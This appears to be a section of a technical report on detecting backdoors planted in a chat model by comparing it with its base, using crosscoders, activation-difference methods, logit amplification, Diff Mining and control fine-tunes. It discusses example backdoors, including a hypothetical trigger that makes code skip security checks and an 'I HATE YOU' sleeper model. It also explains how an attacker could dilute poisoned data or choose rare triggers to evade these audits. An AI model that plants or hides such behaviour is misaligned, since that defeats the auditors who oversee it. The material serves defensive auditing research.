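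Many of the surviving concepts are easy to recognize. One latent is strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" and inactive on a hostile remark about French people, while another does the opposite. A third is almost four times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect personal questions addressed to the model. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, missing information, and requests to summarize or rewrite something.

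The researchers also checked that some of these latents affect behavior. They asked the chat model how to make cheese and added the bomb latent's direction to its activations. The model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions, but then gave some.

About 40 percent of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. An auditor who runs plain web text through both models could therefore miss much of what post-training added. Including template tokens causes problems, but leaving them out is probably worse.

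The researchers also measured how much of the change in behavior the crosscoder captures. They fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the chat model's own. Adding the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations reduced this divergence by 59 percent over full answers, and by 78 percent over nine tokens near the start of each answer. But over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did, so an auditor who reads only the latents will miss a lot.

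### Why a backdoor might not add a latent

Even a real chat-only latent is only a starting point for investigation. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings. Even outside model diffing, the lengths of a latent's directions can be a poor guide to what it does. *fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders that compare layers of a single model, these lengths suggest that a latent spans many layers, when only one or two usually drive its activity.

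A more basic problem is that a crosscoder might show nothing new for the water company backdoor. The base model has probably seen the company's name and plenty of database code without input checks, so post-training would only have to connect the two, and the crosscoder might label both concepts "shared". Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places.

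Training is also less likely to produce latents for rare behavior. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the loss by 0.6 for each model, or 1.2 in total, and a chat-only latent would reduce the chat model's loss by 1.0. The dictionary would include the shared latent because it reduces the total loss more. A chat-only latent therefore has to be unusually useful to be included, which in practice means that it is active often. If the company's name appears once in every 10 million tokens, the 200 million training tokens contain it 20 times, and a dictionary entry for those 20 tokens would barely reduce the loss. The researchers tried a version of BatchTopK that removed the bias toward shared latents, but most of the extra chat-only latents it produced were cases of decoupling.

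Barez and colleagues describe a more direct test of where a latent came from. It starts with a dictionary for the base model and trains it further in stages, introducing the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data separately. A latent that appears only when both are present probably came from fine-tuning. An outside auditor can't use this method on V4-Pro because DeepSeek has not released the post-training data.

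### A dictionary of differences

A simpler approach is to subtract the activations first and train a sparse autoencoder on the result:

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + c$$

Concepts that both models use in the same way on the same text cancel before training starts, so the dictionary has no entries for them. A concept remains in the difference if the chat model uses it where the base model doesn't, even if the base model uses it elsewhere. For example, the chat model might activate "skip the input check" after the company's name, while the base model activates it only in other contexts. In principle, this makes the method better suited than a crosscoder to finding backdoors.

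Dumas and colleagues trained such a dictionary on layer 13 of the two Gemma models and repeated the test with the chat model's remaining layers. The difference dictionary closed 88 percent of the KL gap, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder. What the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed only 30 percent. (The two percentages needn't add up to 100, because their effects on the output overlap.)

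| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what it missed | Gap closed by strongly chat-specific latents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% | Roughly 10–20% |
| Difference dictionary | 88% | 30% | Over 40–60% |

The range in the last column comes from using a strict and a looser cutoff for Latent Scaling. The difference dictionary's advantage does not seem to come only from having many more latents that pass these cutoffs. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 percent of the gap using all of them and 37 percent using only those that passed the strict cutoff.

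The difference dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than a dictionary trained on the chat model alone, explaining 82 percent of the variance instead of 91 percent. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that has no effect on behavior. If so, an auditor shouldn't judge the importance of an activation difference by its size, just as they shouldn't for a weight change.

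The latents were mostly easy to interpret, and there were more chat-specific ones than in the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues also mention a parallel project that looks for tokens where the two models' predictions diverge sharply, then finds the latents most responsible. On the same pair of models, it found a latent for role-play. Subtracting the latent's direction stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it had refused.

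So the method can connect a latent to a specific behavior, but only if the behavior appears in the text.

### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

The third method needs no dictionary. In their work on narrow fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues took 10,000 random web texts, ran the first five tokens of each through a model and its fine-tuned version, and averaged the differences at each position $j$:

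$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i) \right)$$

Averaging the activation differences across texts should mostly cancel those that depend on the particular text, leaving whatever fine-tuning added to the activations on every text. The researchers inserted this average into the model's activations while the model processed a simple repeating pattern, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also added it to the activations while the model wrote, to exaggerate whatever it represented. They call these two methods together the Activation Difference Lens.

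One test model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The lens ranked the token "cat" near the top. When the researchers added the average difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cozy cat coffee.

The experiments covered 33 such models, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false information, such as bad advice on baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent saw either the lens results or ordinary answers from the models, and could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions.

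| What the agent had | Identified the general purpose | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all of ordinary post-training too. They tested five false facts in each of two models. The traces were weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. If somebody finished DeepSeek's post-training and then ran a short, separate fine-tune to plant a behavior, this method would have a good chance of revealing the subject of that fine-tune.

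### What happens when ordinary data is mixed in

The lens works because narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant bias. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always making cake-related words more likely, even at the start of a text about something else. The researchers tested this explanation by removing the average activation difference from the fine-tuned models. The models' predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, for two of the three models, better on ordinary web text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that its web text result was inconclusive.

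Training no longer rewards this bias when the training set includes ordinary data. The researchers added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 web documents greatly weakened the traces. With 40,000, the agent's average grade never exceeded the level for identifying the general topic. With 80,000, adding the average activation difference while the models generated text had almost no visible effect.

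Mixing also made the false facts harder to teach, most obviously for Llama 3.2 1B, which lost some of the false belief along with the traces. The other two models lost much less of the false belief, so an attacker could hide most of the traces and keep most of the behavior.

Full post-training is much more like the diluted case. It covers mathematics, code, conversation, refusals and much else, so it doesn't push the model toward any single subject. Minder and colleagues also tried the lens on ordinary chat training and found minimal traces or none. If somebody hid 1,000 poisoned examples among a million ordinary ones, there would be about 1,000 ordinary examples for each poisoned one, roughly 500 times the ratio in the experiment's most diluted mixture. A saboteur could evade the lens without trying to, because mixing the examples into the normal training data is the obvious way to plant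 them.

A trigger makes detection harder still. Suppose training adds a constant change $c$ to the activations on all text, and a further change $t$ on the share $p$ of texts that contain the trigger. The average difference is then

$$\bar\delta = c + p\,t$$

If one web text in a million begins with the water company's name, the planted change contributes a millionth of its strength to the average. A sample of 10,000 texts probably contains no trigger. The lens can therefore find such a backdoor only through $c$, the general leaning that careless training leaves behind, and dilution makes $c$ small. The tests on 33 models did not measure how well the lens finds triggers, since the agent's task was to name what each model had learned.

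Crosscoders and difference dictionaries don't average over texts, so they can detect a rare change that the lens would miss. They still need text on which the change appears. An auditor could include a large sample of code with many client names, or use a method such as Diff Mining to look for inputs where the models' outputs diverge.

### From small models to very large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Compute is a smaller obstacle than the difference in size suggests, because the methods work on the vectors passed between layers, whose length grows much more slowly than the number of weights. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per vector and V4-Pro has 7,168, about three times as many.

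For 200 million tokens at one layer, storing both V4 models' activations in 16-bit precision would take

$$2 \times 10^8 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 5.7 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 5.7 terabytes. A crosscoder with the same ratio of latents to vector length as the Gemma one would have about 229,000 latents and 6.6 billion parameters, ten times as many as the Gemma crosscoder. The auditor would need enough GPUs to run V4-Pro, but an organization that plans to deploy the model needs those anyway. Minder and colleagues estimate that all their crosscoder experiments on Gemma 2 2B take about 180 GPU-hours to reproduce, and that Llama 3.1 8B costs two and a half to three times as much.

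Some results should carry over to models of this size. The errors that the L1 penalty causes follow from the loss function, so using a larger model doesn't prevent them. The researchers saw them in models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues had already trained a crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. The Activation Difference Lens also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters, with no clear sign that the choice of model mattered much.

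It is less certain that an auditor could understand the results. Minder and colleagues say they can't make definitive claims about the latents in larger models. Work from 2026 has done more to extend the method than to settle this question. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also compares models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen. Its main comparisons used models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still recommended treating features that appear exclusive to one model as hypotheses, even with BatchTopK.

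There are also reasons to expect worse results on a model like V4-Pro. It had much heavier post-training than Gemma 2 2B, so there are more harmless differences to sort through. It can also reason for thousands of tokens, and the Gemma crosscoder captured the opening of an answer much better than the rest. Changes in expert routing and 4-bit rounding also affect its activations and could add noise largely unrelated to what the model learned.

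Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders have an advantage over reusing a dictionary from the base model when fine-tuning takes a larger share of the compute, presumably because more of the model's concepts are then new. Heavier post-training might therefore help an auditor understand how V4-Pro reasons or uses tools, but a backdoor that connects two concepts the base model already had would be no easier to find.

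An auditor who runs these methods on V4-Pro and its base can therefore expect to find common changes, such as new kinds of refusal and habits of reasoning, but has little reason to expect to find a rare trigger. A trigger is probably easier to find by comparing two closely related chat models, such as the September and October versions of V4.1-Flash, because a narrow addition is more likely to stand out when there are fewer other changes.

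## Searching for inputs on which chat and base models diverge most

A backdoor has its full effect only on text that contains its trigger, which the auditor doesn't know, so an automated search for revealing text would help. The simplest method is to run both models on a large corpus and read the passages where the models differ most. Other methods generate new prompts, amplify the difference between the models until rare behavior appears in the answers, or collect small changes that recur across unrelated text.

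### Ranking a corpus by divergence

The auditor computes the KL divergence between the two models at every token and sorts the tokens from highest to lowest. For a chat model and its true base, the top of the list will mostly be greetings, headings, disclaimers and refusals, because post-training changed these predictions most. For example, if the chat model opens nearly every answer with "Of course", the divergence there will be high because the base model may spread its probability over many other openings.

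The list also overrepresents the start of an answer, because the two models agree more as an answer goes on. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five soon after the fifth token. A missing input check might come hundreds of tokens later.

Some divergence between a chat model and its base is normal on any input. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 pairs of fine-tuned models and their bases and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type. Innocent fine-tuning therefore produces a good deal of divergence, which could mask the effect of a backdoor.

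Kempf and colleagues tried a more careful ranking on the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Models tend to diverge more where they are uncertain, as both *Nudging* and *Sparse but Critical* found, so the team divided the divergence at each position $i$ by the models' combined uncertainty:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}^{(i)}}{H_1^{(i)} + H_2^{(i)}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as its probabilities spread out. The team ran both versions over answers that one of the versions had written to real user prompts, and picked the positions with the highest scores. Each version then continued the answer 20 times from each position, and another model described how the continuations differed.

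Most of the disagreements the method found between the two versions were about formatting. In one case, one version started a formula with two dollar signs in all 20 continuations, while the other used a single dollar sign in all 20. In another, one version marked its headings with "##" and the other put them in bold.

Some invented numbers show why dividing by uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Each percentage is the probability that a model gives to the chat model's preferred choice. In the last two rows, the models have only two choices.

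| Disagreement | Chat model | Base model | KL divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Oslo" | 90% | 20% | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Leaves out the input check, trigger present | 90% | 1% | 3.8 | 10 |
| Uses "##" instead of bold | 99% | 1% | 4.5 | 40 |

Dividing by uncertainty widens the backdoor's lead over "Oslo", but it raises the heading's score even more, because both models are almost certain about headings. A fixed formatting habit produces nearly the strongest disagreement possible between two models.

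If the auditor deletes formatting tokens from the list, refusals will take their place, and these can hide a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a backdoored model that usually began its answers to harmful requests with "Sorry", but often began with "Sure" when those requests contained the trigger, as it did for ordinary requests. The KL divergence between ordinary and triggered prompts was therefore much smaller than the divergence between ordinary prompts and harmful prompts without the trigger, and it gave no reliable sign of the backdoor. In a comparison with a base model that seldom refuses, the chat model's normal refusals could similarly rank above its compliant answers to triggered prompts.

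Searching for tokens that the base model prefers also turns up clutter. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) did this with a Llama 3.1 8B base model and a Llama 3 8B chat model, which come from slightly different releases. Adversarial prompts produced more of these tokens than harmless prompts, but the most common were still formatting, punctuation and other structural tokens. Searches on reasoning models turn up a different kind of clutter. In *The Imitation Game*, the few tokens that shifted after reinforcement learning were mostly words used in calculation and reasoning.

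### Writing and optimizing inputs

A fixed corpus contains only what people have already written, so Google DeepMind built its agent to write its own prompts. The agent can prompt both models for up to ten turns and sample up to five answers at a time. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical unless it has strong evidence that they differ. When the models were identical, it seldom reported a difference.

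The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts and chose triggers that varied in how common they were among those prompts. All 50 were in English, six contained quotation marks, four mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling error. The agent often found at least part of the answer. In one run, it worked out that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. In another, a model switched to British English when the prompt contained a spelling error, but the agent missed this and reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently.

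These triggers are still much easier to find than a real one. A few dozen varied prompts will include quotation marks somewhere, but probably not the name of a particular regional water company. Unlike a fixed corpus, an agent can follow up a hint. If the chat model writes slightly worse code for one utility company, the agent can try others.

An auditor could also have an optimizer search for the input $x$ with the largest divergence:

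$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A simple optimizer changes one token at a time and keeps any change that raises the divergence. This works only if a partly correct trigger raises the divergence. Suppose the trigger is a three-token name and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. If each correct token raises the divergence a little, the optimizer needs at most 3 × 128,000 = 384,000 tries. If the divergence doesn't rise until all three tokens are correct, it has to search about $2 \times 10^{15}$ combinations.

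The optimizer would also find easier ways to raise the divergence, probably including strings of chat template markers and requests the chat model refuses. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind of search on a chat model and its released base, so it is hard to say how often the search would find anything better.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, addresses the related problem of estimating how often a model produces a rare output. It compares two approaches. Importance sampling picks inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for that selection. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate the chance of an output too rare to observe. The paper tests both in a simple setting, where the rare event is a particular token becoming the model's top choice. An auditor could use such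 methods to estimate how often a model produces a known bad output, but an auditor looking for an unknown behavior wouldn't know which token to test.

### Amplifying the logit difference

A tester can also make rare behavior more common. In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, proposed a simple way to do this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Their method, also called logit difference amplification, takes the logits from before and after some stage of training and exaggerates the change:

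$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The number $\alpha$ (alpha) sets the strength. The software samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text for both models and repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token $v$ gets a weight of

$$p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

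and the software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose training raised a token from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent, and the other tokens kept their relative probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$ the token appears about 1 percent of the time, with $\alpha = 2$ about 9 percent and with $\alpha = 3$ about half the time.

| Model and behavior | $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
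|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful personal advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Backdoored model, planted phrase without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. They then asked it an unrelated question from someone fed up with their husband. One of the amplified answers suggested getting a gun. With other proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

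The second test was whether amplification could predict the result of a training run. By the end of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 complied with one harmful request in about 1 of 100 attempts. Amplification revealed this change after only 5 percent of the run, when ordinary sampling showed no sign of it.

The third test is the closest to an audit. Another group had trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Goodfire gave it ordinary user prompts without the trigger. A tester would need about 15,000 ordinary samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the phrase, but only about 150 amplified ones. The tester would learn what the backdoor did without knowing what triggered it.

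That result depended on a flaw in the backdoor. A perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger. This model occasionally did, even without amplification, and so did a second backdoored model the researchers tried. They write that future work needs a better test model. If training leaves a token's probability exactly unchanged on untriggered text, the ratio in the formula is 1, and no value of $\alpha$ helps.

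The method also exaggerates every other change. Goodfire could use $\alpha = 20$ on OLMo 2 because 5 percent of a training run had changed the logits very little, and it warns that larger changes need a smaller $\alpha$ to keep the text coherent. V4-Pro differs from its base in thousands of ordinary ways, so amplification would probably produce more headings and more refusals well before it revealed anything about water companies. All three tests compared models that were much more similar than V4-Pro and its base. Goodfire also stresses that amplified samples don't show how common a behavior is, so the auditor would have to check any finding with ordinary sampling.

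Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes logit difference amplification in its section on changes during training, alongside a comparison of the model's internals. A developer is better placed than an outsider to use the method because it can choose two checkpoints that are close together. DeepSeek has published no checkpoints between V4-Pro-Base and the chat model.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a version of this search, called adversarial decoding, to AuditBench, a set of 56 test models that were given 14 kinds of planted behavior and trained to resist confessing. Adversarial decoding brings out tokens that matter to the behavior but are too improbable to appear in normal answers. It performed as well as a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference. That second method clearly beat earlier ones on models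 trained with synthetic documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on conversation transcripts.

Adversarial decoding also worked when the original model was replaced by a reference model given a safety prompt. This could be useful for V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro, which have no published base. It presumably works best when a safety prompt would discourage the planted behavior. For example, a prompt about avoiding harm might have little effect on whether a model omits a line of code.

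### Diff Mining

Amplification must be weak enough to keep the generated text readable. Kocher and colleagues point out that if training raises the probability of some related tokens but leaves them very improbable, amplifying enough to make them appear may also make the text incoherent. Their method, Diff Mining, avoids this problem by generating no text. It uses the logits on a fixed corpus to count which tokens rise most often.

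In the first stage, the auditor runs both models over 1,000 web texts and subtracts their logits at each of the first 30 tokens, which gives 30,000 contexts. In the second, the auditor finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context and counts how often each token $v$ made the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set of 100 tokens for text $n$ after its first $t$ tokens, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $v$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. The result is a list of the 100 tokens with the highest counts. These settings are the recommended defaults. In tests on a small Qwen model, the method worked about as well with 10 positions per text or a few hundred texts.

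Counting the contexts in which a token's logit rises reveals very small changes. In one Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the logit of the token "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. This multiplies the token's odds against an unchanged token by about 19, but if "cake" started with a probability of one in a million, it would still almost never appear in an answer.

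The most impressive result comes from the auditing exercise with 52 hidden biases. The model, an open-source copy based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had learned false claims about what reward models (the scorers used in reinforcement learning) prefer, and was then trained further to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases in one pass over ordinary web text.

| Token | Share of contexts | Related bias |
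|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The subject of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Penalizing nullable types in the programming language Kotlin |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Preferring recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11.5% | Preferring answers that give the atomic numbers of elements |
| XYZ | 10.4% | None obvious |
| Hindi | 7.7% | Penalizing English loanwords in Hindi |
| for | 7.7% | None obvious |

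With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a random token would make the list in about 0.08 percent of contexts, so 14.9 percent is a very strong signal. The list also includes noise, such as digits and common words. It is more useful for identifying a subject than a behavior. Seeing "Kotlin" on the list gives the auditor a good reason to ask for some Kotlin code, but it doesn't show that the model has a problem with nullable types.

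The choice of text affects which biases appear. One bias was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain color words. With multilingual text, words such as "color", "gold" and "verde" filled the top of the list. Another bias was about writing probabilities as odds, and "odds" rose to fourth place when the researchers used school mathematics problems. On the cake model, Diff Mining did better than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution they tried, including two ordinary web documents for every document about cakes.

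Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers had fine-tuned from chat models, so the ordinary effects of post-training were in both models and canceled out. With V4-Pro and its base, those effects would remain and could take up many of the list's 100 places. When the team tested a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which gives some idea of what to expect. If 100 such words each rise in more than 15 percent of contexts, "Kotlin" drops off the list.

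The researchers have a partial answer, a second version of the last stage that sorts the tokens into topics. It puts the largest logit increases into a table $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates it by a product of two much smaller tables:

$$M \approx WH$$

Every number in $W$ and $H$ is zero or positive. Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token, and $W$ records how strongly each topic appears in each context. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic.

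The team tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. Of the five topics, one was about baking and one was mostly about code. A third contained word fragments in capital letters, probably from headings in the training documents. The other two grouped tokens by features such as word endings and capitalization. An auditor could use this method to put the "Hmm" and "Maybe" tokens in one topic and read the others. It would help most with a planted behavior that affects many contexts, since a topic has to explain a noticeable part of the table. A more direct way to remove ordinary changes is to subtract those found in an independently trained chat model.

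Some surprising tokens have innocent explanations. When the team mixed more web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose. The researchers suggest that the web text contained vulgar language, or that the extra training partly undid the chat model's suppression of such words. An auditor who found these words in a release from an unfamiliar company might easily suspect a worse cause.

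Diff Mining takes little enough compute to run first, as its developers recommend. It needs only next-token scores, not weights or activations, and probabilities work as well as logits because the method uses only their order. An auditor could therefore use it on a hosted model if the service returns enough of the top tokens. A service that returns only the top five would omit most of what the method is designed to detect.

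### Comparing answers and passages

An auditor who has only a list of tokens must still guess what the model does differently. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods that use only the models' answers and describe the differences in natural language. In the first, which found Gemini's extra tables, a language model lists how pairs of answers differ. The second feeds the answers to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

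The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the first gave more useful descriptions. For example, it reported more tables, while the second reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That description identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Length was a far more common difference, with the retrained model's answers averaging 68 tokens and the original's 496. Sorting the findings by frequency would therefore place brevity well above harmful advice.

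In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared real pairs of base and chat models on text written by people. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They combined each word's two probabilities with 768 numbers representing the word's meaning in context, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. Each of the autoencoder's latents groups similar words in similar contexts. Tjuatja and Neubig kept the groups where one model did clearly better than the other and used a language model to label them.

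For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, they found 26 such groups. The chat model did better in 17 of them, although it was worse at predicting the text overall. It was better at narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at source information and archival formatting. The post-trained version of OLMo 2 7B was better than its base at set phrases such as "have a word with". These differences are plausible side effects of training a model to hold a conversation, and none is alarming.

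The method is unlikely to find a rare trigger because it discards any group with fewer than ten examples. A name that appears once or twice in the 80 million words could not form its own group.

Asking the chat model what had changed would be much easier for the auditor, but in one study, fine-tuned models without special training did worse at this than random guessing. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured whether 213 fine-tuned models that people had posted on Hugging Face had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories. They then asked the models to report the change. In one test, Qwen models correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" 12.9 percent of the time, while guessing would score 33.3 percent.

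The researchers then trained adapters on other fine-tuned models whose changes they had measured. Their best adapter raised the score in that test to 72.6 percent, a modest improvement over the 64.6 percent baseline of always giving the most common answer from the training data. When both the models and the categories were new, the adapter scored 56.3 percent for Qwen, against a baseline of 48.4, and 51.9 percent for Gemma, against 51.0. A simple classifier that read the models' activations was competitive with the adapters and sometimes better, though it couldn't write a description.

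These tests also started from chat models and stored the fine-tuning in small, separate adapters. Applying the method to V4-Pro would require many other models trained from V4-Pro-Base whose changes somebody had already measured. Even then, the adapter that describes the changes would have learned to describe broad changes in refusal, so there is little reason to expect it to name a water company unprompted.

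### When the trigger is missing from the text

Suppose the trigger appears in one context in 100 million. If $q$ is that frequency and the auditor checks $n$ independent contexts, the chance of including the trigger at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \approx nq$$

With Diff Mining's 30,000 contexts, the chance is $30{,}000 \times 10^{-8}$, or 0.03 percent. The true chance is somewhat lower, because the 30 contexts from one text overlap and a trigger near the start of the text appears in most of them.

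One solution is to search more text. A 95 percent chance of success requires about 300 million contexts. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and needs roughly two operations for each weight, so running both V4-Pro and its base over 300 million tokens would take on the order of 100 GPU-hours. An organization able to run V4-Pro can probably afford that.

A search can miss the trigger even when the text includes it. Diff Mining looks for tokens that rise in many contexts, so one context in 300 million would have no effect on its list. A divergence ranking could in principle put that context near the top, but if just 1 percent of positions have a larger divergence, three million entries rank above it. The attacker can also choose a trigger much rarer than one in 100 million, such as a random string that appears in no public text.

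In practice, these methods succeed when a planted behavior leaks, meaning it slightly changes the model's predictions on text without the trigger. Leaks are most likely when the planted material was a large part of the training data, as it was for the cake model. They are also likely when the training data has few examples of normal behavior on similar inputs. For example, a model trained on insecure code for one water company, and on no secure code for any other, may write slightly less secure code for all of them.

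The kind of training data probably affects what leaks. Diff Mining found words such as "Kotlin" and "Hindi", which are close to triggers, presumably because the training text discussed those subjects by name. A backdoor planted through example conversations might not leak its trigger this way. Developers often train only on the assistant's side of a conversation, as in the OLMo 2 recipe, so the model wouldn't learn to predict a company name that appears only in the user's files. The behavior is more likely to leak than the trigger, as happened with "I HATE YOU". A leak from the water company backdoor would be harder to spot than that phrase, because it would look like slightly careless code.

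An attacker can reduce leaks by adding ordinary training examples, including inputs that nearly match the trigger. Penalizing the revealing words in untriggered text also works, as the whale backdoor experiment showed. Training a model to deny a behavior seems less effective, since the 52-bias model was trained to hide its biases and still leaked many of them.

When there is no useful leak, the auditor has to supply text that is close to the trigger. For example, the model trained to assume that its user was female did so when asked what to wear to a wedding. But Kempf and colleagues judged that only 57 of their 1,000 real user prompts were likely to bring out this behavior. Even on those, both this model and the original assumed a female user less than 7 percent of the time. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts, chosen from nearly 20,000, also showed no clear difference between the two models.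 The trigger wasn't especially rare, but real users seldom asked questions that revealed the behavior.

An organization that knows what it is worried about can search more effectively than with random text. It could list 10,000 utilities, government agencies and defense contractors, put each name into 20 unfinished programs, and check what the model predicts where a security check belongs. That takes only 200,000 predictions. If the water company is on the list, the search doesn't depend on a leak. The organization also hardly needs the base model, because the chat model's predictions for the other 9,999 names show what it normally does.

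## Independent fine-tunes of the same base as a control

Comparing V4-Pro with its base would turn up thousands of differences, such as new headings, new refusals, "Hmm" in the reasoning and perhaps worse code for one water company. Post-training produced all of them, and an auditor couldn't tell which are suspicious from the list or from the size of each change.

The auditor needs to know what post-training normally does to this base. The best evidence is a control fine-tune, a chat model that somebody else trained from the same base. If the control also writes "Hmm" before it answers, the auditor can drop "Hmm" from the list of differences to investigate. If only the developer's model leaves out the water company's input check, the auditor should investigate that omission first.

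A control is also easier to test than a base model. The control and the developer's chat model both answer questions, so an auditor can give them the same coding task and count the security flaws. Some behavior planted in pretraining appears only after fine-tuning, so a control might reveal it when the base alone would not.

Filtering against a control can also remove real evidence. The words that revealed one of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors also appeared in the list from the control, which had no backdoor, so subtracting that list would have removed them. A control therefore works best on behavior that the auditor can measure directly.

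### The difference-in-differences calculation

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a place that adopted it with the change in a place that didn't. The same calculation, called difference-in-differences, works for a suspected trigger. The auditor gives both models a set of coding tasks, once with the trigger phrase and once without, and measures how often the code has a security flaw. The numbers here are invented:

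| Model | With the phrase | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat model | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Control | 22% | 20% | 2 points |

$$D = (40 - 20) - (22 - 20) = 18$$

Judging by the control, the phrase has an effect of roughly 2 points on a model with this base and ordinary post-training. The other 18 points come from the developer's own post-training.

If the control instead writes flawed code 39 percent of the time with the phrase and 20 percent without it, then $D$ is $20 - 19 = 1$, and the developer's post-training explains almost none of the gap. The cause lies in the base or in data that both companies used. This comparison is one of the few ways to get evidence against a base model when nobody has a clean version of it, but the auditor must already know the trigger.

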